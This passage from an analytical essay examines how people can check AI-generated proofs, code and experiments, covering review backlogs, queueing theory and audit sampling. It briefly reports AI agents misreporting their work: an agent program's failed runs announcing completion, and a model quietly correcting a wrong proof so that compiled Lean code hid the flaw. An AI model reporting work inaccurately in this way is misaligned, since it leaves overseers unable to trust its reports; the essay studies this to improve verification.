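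Lean: size of solution up to *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of input up to *m* + 5 derivatives

Both arguments add up contributions from infinitely many frequencies, and each additional derivative of the input makes the high-frequency contributions smaller. With *m* + 4 derivatives, the contributions shrink roughly as the inverse cube of the frequency, and with *m* + 5, as the inverse fourth power. Both rates make the sum finite in two dimensions, so this step of the paper looks sound, but Lean has checked only the weaker version. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound a pressure term by different methods and get different bounds.

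None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it does. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Such mismatches arise because an agent translating a proof keeps revising the code until it compiles, and any valid proof of the theorem will compile. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the code compiled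 might have concluded that the original proof was right.

A mismatch between the paper and the Lean code matters less to readers who only need to know that the theorem is true, because they can rely on the code once they have checked the final statement. Readers who want to learn the method from the paper, or to use its four-derivative bound elsewhere, have no machine check to rely on.

Bastounis and colleagues say that comparing the two versions is delicate and very time-consuming, although GPT-6 Astra took only about three minutes to describe each of the two differences when they asked it about that part of the proof. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result concerns the hardest possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a careful reader would fail on an ordinary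 paper.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

About 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might be faulty. Three manuscripts were withdrawn, and others later needed corrections for errors that had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean proof.

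Finding the sign error took less than a day, but that is a poor guide to how long it would take to confirm that the other manuscripts are correct, because a reviewer can refute a proof by finding one wrong step but must check every step to confirm it. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that checking each of their own agents' drafts takes three working days, which they think is probably too low. At that rate, one person would need nearly ten years to check 722 manuscripts. The three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, since few of the manuscripts can have had a careful reader by then.

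Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Knowing how many there were would help readers judge the unformalised results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 100 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of those it can't solve. If it failed on 100 problems, 5 of its 105 apparent solutions would be wrong, but if it failed on 2,000, 100 of its 200 apparent solutions would be wrong.

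An earlier project published its failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a semi-automated attempt on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, and most of those turned out to be rediscoveries. The price of a useful result therefore includes the time spent on the candidates that fail:

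checking cost per useful result = checking cost per candidate / share of candidates that are useful

If 13 of 200 candidates are useful, reviewers have to check about 15 for each useful one. A newer model may produce a much higher share of useful candidates. A Lean proof removes most of the work of rejecting wrong candidates, but reviewers still have to reject trivial or known ones.

Bad writing makes a proof harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. The mathematicians quoted by Infobae agree that understanding all the material could take months or years.

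On 26 October OpenAI released two further results, a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It also said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding this 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Withholding the proof may save other mathematicians from spending time on a false result, but it also means that five people are looking for errors when hundreds might otherwise do so.

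### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have long been able to check code with little effort by using automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A test shows whether the program behaves correctly on those inputs, but not whether it behaves correctly on others or whether anyone will be able to maintain the code.

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much automated tests miss. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to judge 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the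 changes that passed.

Some rejected changes passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Ignoring conventions makes the code harder for the next programmer to understand, even if the program's users might not consider it an error.

The maintainers were also an imperfect standard. When METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI changes by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. With only 47 changes, the true approval rate for accepted human-written changes could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted AI rate between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

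The comparison also put the AI models at a disadvantage, because they got one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better. The study still shows that passing these tests was a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept the code.

METR had the maintainers record how long each review took, but its report doesn't give the times. The human-written changes for these problems averaged about 17 lines, which would take about five minutes to review at the 200 lines an hour recommended in the earlier evidence on reading code. Agents' changes are often much longer.

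A program that checks other programs' results can contain errors too. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a tool that produced numerical bounds and certificates that a separate program could check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After the agents repaired it, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and new calculations brought the total to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but their certificates had not justified them.

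### Rerunning a machine-learning experiment

A machine-learning experiment consists of code and data, so another researcher should be able to rerun it, but published papers often omit details needed to do so. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, one researcher tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. An agent that saves all its code and settings removes this obstacle, but a successful rerun is still weaker evidence than it seems.

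Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the *seed* fixes them. Rerunning the code with the same seed shows that the reported score came from that code, but not that the new method is better than the old one, because another seed might reverse the result.

Suppose a new method scores one point higher than an old one, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer needs about

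runs per method = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

or 16 runs of each method. If the true difference is half a point, the number rises to 64. The check can therefore take many times as much computing as the experiment itself, if the agent ran each method only once.

Choices that the write-up leaves out can also mislead a reviewer. If an agent tries 20 equally good variants, runs each once and reports only the best, that variant will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average by luck. Rerunning it with new seeds would expose luck that came from the seeds, but if the variant won because it happened to suit the particular test questions, only new data would show that. A reviewer therefore needs a record of everything the agent tried, and time to read it.

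The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for that record. In a benchmark of 97 full scientific workflows, three-quarters of the failed runs from one widely used agent program still ended with a message that the work was complete.

Even a flawless experiment may fail to answer the research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same starting points as two human teams that were preparing conference papers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed substantial engineering over six days, but the original authors rejected both of its papers. A repeat of one of the studies with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in similar failures.

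Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. These authors were also unusually well qualified to judge because they had been working on the same problem. A reviewer without that experience would need longer to reach an equally informed verdict, and most agent-written papers will not have a reviewer who has it.

A study by Google points the other way. Its system ScientistTwo used the same Claude model for coding and experiments, and nine reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. However, each task came with a program to score the results, which makes success much easier to recognise. Google also ran the evaluation itself, and reviewers' ratings don't establish that a paper is correct.

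### Laboratory work and conceptual argument

A computer can recalculate the statistics from an experiment on bacteria, but someone has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the bacteria behave the same way again. That takes materials, equipment and however long the bacteria need to grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how microbiologist José Penadés's team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google's AI system Co-Scientist suggested the same explanation within two days.

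The decade includes the time the team spent thinking of the idea, so testing alone would have taken less. But this suggestion was easy to check only because the team had already done the work. A laboratory that received five such suggestions about an open question would have to choose which to test first. Gusev and Bernal Neira asked their agents for experimental proposals in catalysis. The agents produced eight programmes of experiments, and nobody has run any of them.

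Reading the report of an experiment isn't enough to check its result. When large projects repeated published experiments, they got the same result for 36% of those in psychology and 61% of those in experimental economics. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the second experiment may differ in a way that affects the result, and finding out may take a third experiment.

Formal proof can help with the theory behind an experiment. Researchers have used Lean to formalize two theories of how gases stick to surfaces, with their assumptions made explicit. Lean can confirm what follows from the assumptions, but only measurements can show whether a real gas satisfies them.

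Neither a proof assistant nor an experiment can settle most disagreements about conceptual arguments, such as those in philosophy or policy. A computer can check whether the conclusion follows once someone has formalized the argument, but the dispute is usually about the premises or what the words mean. Reviewers can look for counterexamples and unstated assumptions, but finding none is evidence for the argument only if they searched thoroughly, and nobody can say in advance how long that takes.

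Some of these errors also occur in technical work, where they are easier to pin down. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that defined a property as holding perfectly but gave a construction that satisfied it only statistically. The first human reviewers missed this fatal error, and an AI reviewer caught it. An argument about whether a policy is "safe" can also shift between two meanings of the word, but without exact definitions its author can dispute whether the meaning has changed.

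### Whether a result is new or important

Lean accepts a correct proof whether the theorem is new or already known. OpenAI's ten results of August all had Lean proofs. OpenAI initially said that the problems behind them had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

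Software can search for earlier work, but a failed search is weak evidence that a result is new. One tool for checking whether mathematical results are new found nothing when the earlier source was missing from the collections it searched. In practice, "new" means that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach. Another automated system selected 77 results from problems it had found in 51,000 papers, and experts reviewed 15 of the results. One of the system's results later turned out to be already known.

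Importance is even harder to check, because experts reading the same manuscript agree only weakly about it. Later use by other researchers is better evidence, but it can take years to appear. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions answered in the 722 manuscripts, because the questions were so specific. A very specific question can still matter, but if the model chose it, nobody first had to decide that it was worth months of work.

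### What researchers have measured

Few measurements exist of the effort needed to check a proof, an experiment, a program or an argument. The broadest evidence comes from the survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. But the survey measured checking against time saved, not the number of results, so it can't show how much effort it takes to check one proof or experiment.

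In the table below, a dash means that none of the studies described so far measured the cost.

| Output | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step, given the definitions | Whether the statement means what the author claims | 17 hours to formalise and check the Navier–Stokes proof; human part — |
| Written proof | Little until someone formalises it | Every step | — |
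| Code | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Other behaviour, and whether others can maintain it | About 5 hours per 1,000 lines, to find somewhat more than half the errors |
| Medical paper | Arithmetic and consistency of the figures | Study design, and whether the results support the conclusions | About 2 hours per reviewer, to find about 30% of major errors |
| Machine-learning experiment | Whether the code produces the reported scores | Whether the comparison is fair and answers the question | — |
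| Laboratory result | Statistics calculated from the recorded data | Whether the result recurs when someone repeats the experiment | — |
| Conceptual argument | Whether the conclusion follows, once formalised | Premises and the meaning of terms | — |

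## How a backlog forms and when review sets the pace

The stage with the least capacity, called the *bottleneck*, sets the output of the whole process, even if another stage takes longer. Suppose a laboratory's cultures need three weeks to grow, but its incubators hold 600 at a time, so it can finish 200 a week. The laboratory's one statistician can check 50 results a week, and nobody uses a result before that check. The laboratory then produces 50 usable results a week, and the statistician is the bottleneck. A faster-growing strain would deliver each culture sooner but wouldn't increase the number of usable results, while a second statistician would double it.

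### How long work waits

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the size of a backlog to the time that work spends in it:

backlog = arrival rate × average wait

If 10 experiments arrive each day and wait an average of four days for review, an average of 40 are waiting at any time. This relationship, called Little's law, applies to long-run averages and holds for almost any queue that isn't steadily growing, regardless of the order in which people read the experiments.

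A long wait doesn't prove that capacity is too small. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study that found average times of nine to eighteen months from submission to publication, depending on the field. A journal that publishes 100 papers a month and takes a year over each has 1,200 future papers in process, even if it keeps up with new arrivals. A temporary extra effort could permanently shorten that queue. Suppose instead that a team's agents finish 40 experiments a day while its members read 10. If the team cleared a backlog of 600, the backlog would return to 600 after another 20 working days.

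Queues also form when reviewers have time to spare on average, because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to read on Monday can't save the free hours for Thursday, when six reports arrive. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, where *ρ* stands for utilisation (load divided by capacity),

average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × average time per review

| Utilisation | Average wait, in review times | Wait if a review takes two hours |
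|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 working hours |
| 80% | 4 | 8 working hours |
| 90% | 9 | 18 working hours |
| 95% | 19 | 38 working hours |
| 99% | 99 | 198 working hours |
| 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When reviewers go from being busy 80% of the time to 95%, their load rises by less than a fifth, but the wait for a review becomes nearly five times as long. An organisation that tries to keep its reviewers fully busy will therefore get slow reviews, even though the reviewers can handle the work on average.

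The model assumes a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival and whose average speed never changes. Items arrive independently, and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Waits can be shorter in practice. With five reviewers sharing one queue at 95% utilisation, the average wait is about 3.5 times the length of an average review, compared with 19 times for a single reviewer, because an item waits only when all five are busy. If every review took equally long, a single reviewer's queue would be half as long.

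Agents can also make waits much longer by delivering work in batches. If items arrive ten at a time, the average wait for one reviewer who is busy 80% of the time rises from 4 review times to 26.5. Releasing hundreds of manuscripts on one day is an extreme case.

The assumption that reviewers work at a constant speed is probably the least realistic. Reviewers who see a queue growing tend to read faster or approve without reading, and authors who wait too long may withdraw. A stable queue therefore doesn't show whether capacity is sufficient or reviews have become shallower.

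### Work that comes back

Reviewers also create some of their own load, since work they send back usually returns. If they send back a share *q* of what they read each time, and the agents always resubmit, the average number of reviews per item is

1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1 / (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 30%, each item needs about 1.43 reviews on average. If first reviews of new work take up 70% of a reviewer's available time, repeat reviews fill the rest, and the queue grows without limit.

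The formula assumes that a revised item takes as long to review as a new one and is just as likely to be sent back. If later reviews take half as long, sending back 30% of items adds about 21% to the load instead of 43%. The added load also depends heavily on how much of the work is bad. In the invented team, one experiment in ten contains an error, so rework would add at most about 11% if reviewers raised no false alarms. If reviewers sent back half of everything, as METR's maintainers might have done with AI-written code that had passed its tests, the load would double.

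A more careful reviewer finds more errors, so more work comes back to be reviewed again. Training people to find more errors can therefore lengthen the backlog, which is a good reason to have careful reviewers early, before the queue is full.

### What faster production can add

If review takes a fifth of the total time needed for a result, then by Amdahl's law faster production can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of five. How close an organisation gets to that limit depends on who does the reviewing.

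Suppose a researcher spends four days producing a result and one day checking it. If agents take over production, the researcher can spend the whole week checking and finish five results instead of one. But if a colleague does the checking and has no spare time, faster production doesn't increase the number of finished results. If checking took up only half of the colleague's time, output can at most double. The fivefold gain requires people to switch from producing results to reviewing them full time, which they may not want to do or be good at.

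The law also assumes that checking a result takes as long as before. An agent's result might take two days to check because nobody in the group remembers how it was produced, which would lower the limit to 2.5. Better tools that halved the original checking time would raise the limit to 10.

### Managing the bottleneck

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management consultant, popularised the *theory of constraints* in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. He argued that time lost at the bottleneck delays the whole process, and that saving time at any other stage gains nothing. He advised managers to find the bottleneck, get as much as possible out of its existing capacity, and make every other stage follow its pace before paying for more capacity. They should then check again, because the bottleneck may have moved.

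The invented team could review more experiments in the same hours by having agents run the tests and collect the logs before a person opens an experiment. If this cut the reading time from 120 minutes to 90 without making the review worse, the team's 20 hours a day would cover 13 experiments instead of 10.

The team could keep the agents to the reviewers' pace by limiting *work in progress*, which is work started but not finished. For example, agents might start a new experiment only while fewer than 20 are running or waiting for review. At 10 reviews a day, the average time from start to approval would then be no more than two days, by Little's law. Without the limit, an experiment that joined the queue after 20 working days would wait 60 more.

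Output stays at 10 experiments a day under the limit. Its main benefit is that people find errors before many other experiments depend on them. Idle agents can also do work that makes reviewing easier, such as repeating a run with new random seeds. But the team gives up the chance to pick the best 10 of 40 experiments, which could be worth a lot if some are much better than others.

If reviewers could eventually read an experiment properly in half an hour, they would keep up with all 40 a day, and a shortage of computing time or good ideas might hold the team back instead.

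Software companies may already have too much work in progress. An article published by O'Reilly argues that faster coding sends more unfinished work to the same later stages, such as design review, testing and release. It cites data on 28 million automated workflows from CircleCI, a company that sells tools for testing and releasing code. Activity on separate working copies of the code was very high, while the flow of changes into the main version was flat or falling. A bottleneck after coding would produce this pattern, but so would developers trying out more ideas they never intended to merge.

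### Two readers and a swarm of agents

Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment is the clearest documented case of reviewers falling behind. They gave groups of agents a topic or field, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Their subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Twenty-two of the potential papers were complete drafts, nine shared one long summary document, and 14 existed only as notes.

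If each of the 53 items took three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check them all. If the runs lasted four weeks, two people doing nothing but checking could have put in about 40 working days. Utilisation would have been about 4, the same as for the invented team.

The drafts and summaries run to 1,699 pages, so the three-day assumption means reading about 11 pages a day, not counting the notes. That is probably fast for someone checking mathematics line by line. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because the two researchers would have fallen behind unless they could check an item in about six hours.

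The lack of review didn't slow the agents down. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that most of the calendar time was spent waiting for the usage caps on their subscriptions to reset. A bigger subscription would have let the agents produce more, but it would also have made the backlog larger, because the researchers could vouch only for what they had time to read.

The caps also affected what kind of work piled up, because the researchers had to choose between writing up old results and looking for new ones. They roughly estimated that turning results into a paper took more computation than obtaining them, partly because their instructions called for five fresh AI reviewers at every stage of a draft.

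A similar gap appeared at Google, a much larger organisation. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, its ScientistTwo system generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them.

### From written code to released software

The swarm experiment shows a backlog but doesn't measure how much work gets finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures this for software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request.

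The table shows output about six months after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Stage | Interactive agents alone | All three tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In this study, commits rose 180% and releases 30% for all three tools together, while lines of code rose 741% and releases 20% for interactive agents alone. The 30% figure leaves out autonomous agents because they can't issue releases themselves. If they were left out of the commit figure too, it would fall to about 140%, so most of the gap between commits and releases would remain.

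Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted the model to the figures for autocomplete and found that more code is a poor substitute for that effort. The model implies that without more human effort in the later stages, even unlimited code would raise the number of files by at most 59% and the number of releases by about 9%. Agents have raised output by more than the model predicts from code alone, which suggests that they also help with some of the later stages.

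This is good evidence that something after coding limits the gains, but weaker evidence that review does. The researchers didn't measure reviewing time, and the later stages also include deciding what to build and preparing a release. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, so the number of releases could understate the gain. Their model also assumes that, unless automation is complete, AI output is worth nothing until a person reviews it, so it can't describe a company that merges code nobody has read.

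Software may face another bottleneck after its release. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people don't have the time to discover them. If people lack the time, faster code review would do little to help.

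### Bottlenecks in AI research

Companies that build AI have more potential bottlenecks than app developers do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how far AI could speed up its own improvement. They consider shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for training models, running experiments and running the AI systems that do the research. Review would belong under labour, though they don't treat it separately, because people could hold up research if AI can do only some parts of it.

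One of their examples has the same structure as Amdahl's law. Suppose training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. The overall efficiency *A* is then

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both processes have an efficiency of 2, the overall efficiency is 1. If AI improves only the second process, the overall efficiency can never exceed 2. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily unless AI also starts to improve the first process.

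Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, such as making an existing model run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, which take a lot of resources to verify. Their prediction is based on first principles rather than measurement. If it is right, the resources needed for verification will influence which kinds of research speed up as well as the overall pace.

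By one rough estimate, each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. In the accompanying model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if that figure reached 15%. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the true figure is lower if those reports count code that is still waiting for review.

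Computing power could easily be a tighter limit than review. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If an experiment occupies scarce chips for three weeks and a person can check it in two days, a few reviewers can keep up with many experiments running at once. If agents then proposed more experiments, the queue for chips would grow before the queue for reviewers did.

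Catalini and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that verification becomes the bottleneck as automation gets cheaper. Achim presents his model of peer review as a formal version of their argument. The argument is convincing when people must verify everything and verification doesn't get cheaper, because every other stage can then speed up until only verification limits the pace. It is less convincing when chips or laboratory equipment stay scarce, and it doesn't apply to work that people use without verifying it.

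### When work moves ahead without review

The pace of research also depends on when people check the work. A check between steps limits how fast agents can produce anything, while a check at the end limits only how fast people can approve finished work. Before their experiment, Gusev and Bernal Neira had built tools that required them to check each result before the agents could continue. They say this mostly made the agents stop and wait. When they stopped checking between steps, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had, though better models and a simpler setup probably explain some of the difference.

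An organisation can also let some finished work skip human review, as the company that doubled its output of pull requests did with nearly a third of them. If everything else still needs a reviewer,

maximum output = review capacity / (1 − share that skips review)

If half of the experiments the invented team uses go unreviewed, it can use 20 a day instead of 10. If three-quarters do, it can use all 40. Reading speed then no longer limits the team's output, and adding agents would increase output further only if a still larger share went unreviewed. But the team would be using 30 experiments a day that none of its members had read. If it picked those 30 at random and one in ten experiments contained an error, three experiments with errors would enter its work every day, on average.

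## Estimating the errors in work nobody has read

One in ten of the invented team's experiments contains an error. A real team has to estimate this share before it can judge the risk of using unread work. It can do so with an *audit sample*, a random selection of items that people examine closely to estimate the error rate of the rest.

A random selection uses a chance procedure that gives each item a known probability of being picked. A spot check, where readers choose for themselves, can mislead because they may favour short reports or familiar topics. Suppose that half of 10,000 results are short, with errors in 0.1% of them, and half are long, with errors in 5%. A team that checks 300 short results has a 74% chance of finding no errors, although about 255 of the 10,000 results are wrong. Checking more short results wouldn't measure the error rate among the long ones.

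Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, which doctors and patients report only if they notice them and take the trouble. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the part of their agents' output they checked, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish how much of the rest is sound. They propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change.

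### Three hundred results without an error

Suppose agents produce 10,000 results, and a person reads 300 of them at random and finds no error. If a share *p* of all the results were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% that is 4.9%, and for higher error rates it is lower still. The reader can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the results are wrong, which is 100 of them. This is an example of the *rule of three*:

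upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / number of items read

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no complications because none had happened yet.

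The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If 1% of the results were wrong, about one such sample in twenty would still contain no error. The 1% is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and the true number of wrong results could be zero. The bound hardly depends on how many results are unread, so a sample of 300 correct results from a million would give the same 1%, which would allow for up to 10,000 wrong results.

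If the reader finds three errors among the 300, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

These figures assume that the reader finds every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly people looked for them. Readers in experiments have typically found between a quarter and a third of the errors. Allowing for this gives

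upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / (number of items read × detection rate)

If the reader finds only a third of the errors, the bound rises to about 3%, or 300 wrong results. The reader would have to check 900 results to bring it back to 1%. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* makes the same adjustment for medical tests that miss some infections.

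The formula does not account for false alarms, which is reasonable if someone investigates each suspected error until it is clear whether it is real. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains this for tests on cattle.

Rare errors are far harder to rule out. To show that a type of error occurs in at most one result in 10,000, the reader would have to check about 30,000 results without finding one, which is three times as many as the agents have produced. A reader who catches only a third of such errors would have to check about 90,000. If exactly one of the 10,000 existing results contained such an error, the reader would have to go through 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of even opening the one that contains it.

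### Sampling some groups more heavily

In *stratified sampling*, a team divides the work into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It then estimates the total number of wrong results by adding up, over all groups,

group size × share of the group's sample that is wrong

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 results are routine and 1,000 use new methods. The team reads 150 from each group and finds no errors in the routine sample and 15 in the new-methods sample. It estimates that 0% of the 9,000 and 10% of the 1,000 are wrong, or 100 results in total. If the team didn't weight the groups by size, it would take the 15 errors in 300 results to mean that 5% of all results were wrong, and estimate 500.

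For the most precise estimate, the number read from each group should be proportional to

group size × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the error rate the team expects in that group. If it expects 0.1% among routine results and 10% among the others, it should read about the same number from each, even though one group is nine times as large. The standard error of the estimated total is then about 34 results, compared with 60 for a simple random sample of 300.

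This division works less well for showing that errors are absent. If both samples of 150 contained no errors, the 95% upper bound would be about 180 wrong results, compared with 100 for a simple random sample of 300, because the team would have read so few of the routine results. Adding the two groups' separate bounds would give 200, which is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism.

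### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A team may only need to decide whether to use a batch of results. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed *acceptance sampling* at Bell Telephone Laboratories to make such decisions about manufactured goods. An inspector examines *n* items from a batch, accepts the batch if at most *c* are faulty, and rejects it otherwise.

The three plans below all have about a 5% chance of accepting a batch in which 1% of the results are wrong, assuming the reader finds every error in the sample. They differ in how often they accept a batch with far fewer errors.

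| Results read (*n*) | Errors allowed (*c*) | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% wrong | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 475 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

A team that reads 300 results and allows no errors will reject about a quarter of the batches in which only one result in a thousand is wrong. If the team reads more results, it can allow an occasional error without accepting many bad batches.

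The limit should be higher if the team can't tell false alarms from real errors. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives an example for tapeworm infection. Health officials who test 500 people can accept up to 14 positive results and still conclude that fewer than 1% are infected, because the test is sometimes positive for a healthy person. They have to know how often this happens to set the limit correctly.

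In one of Dodge and Romig's schemes, inspectors examine every item in a rejected batch and replace the faulty ones. If a team did this with batches of 10,000 results, reading 300 from each and rejecting the batch if any of those were wrong, at most about 0.12% of the results it used would be wrong on average. This limit would hold whatever the agents' error rate, because few errors could get through if the agents made few, and the team would reject and read nearly every batch if they made many.

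The worst case occurs when about one result in 300 is wrong. The team would then reject 63% of the batches and have to read the other 9,700 results in each rejected batch. A team that is auditing because it has too few readers couldn't do that. It could return rejected batches to the agents, but it would have to audit the revised versions too.

### Deciding after each result

A *sequential design* lets the reader decide after each result whether to accept the batch, reject it or read on. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. Suppose a team wants to accept batches with 0.1% wrong and reject batches with 1% wrong, with at most about a 5% chance of a mistake in either case. After each result, the team calculates how many times more probable the findings so far would be at the 1% rate than at the 0.1% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each error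 multiplies it by 10, and each correct result multiplies it by 0.99/0.999. The team accepts the batch when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19.

In practice, the reader follows these rules:

- Accept after 326 results without an error. Each error found adds about 255 results to that number.
- Reject if the second error comes within the first 185 results, or the third within about the first 440. Later errors have limits that continue in the same steps.
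- Otherwise, read another result.

On average, the reader would stop after about 415 results if 0.1% of the batch were wrong and after about 240 if 1% were. The fixed plan that allows two errors has similar chances of a mistake but always requires reading 630 results.

The team has to choose the limits before it starts reading. If it plans to read 300 results, finds an error in the last one and keeps reading until the error rate looks acceptable, it can no longer claim the original plan's 95% confidence.

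### Estimating what readers missed

The bound of 3% relied on knowing that the reader finds a third of the errors. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, point out that one reader's counts aren't enough to estimate that fraction. A reader who reports ten errors could have found all the errors there were, or only ten out of a hundred.

*Capture–recapture*, a method from ecology for counting animals, solves this with a second reader. Suppose one reader finds 20 errors in a set of results and another, working independently, finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reader found 10 of the first reader's 20 errors, which suggests a detection rate of a half. The second reader's 15 errors are then about half of the total, so there are about 30 in all. In general,

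estimated total = errors found by first reader × errors found by second reader / errors found by both

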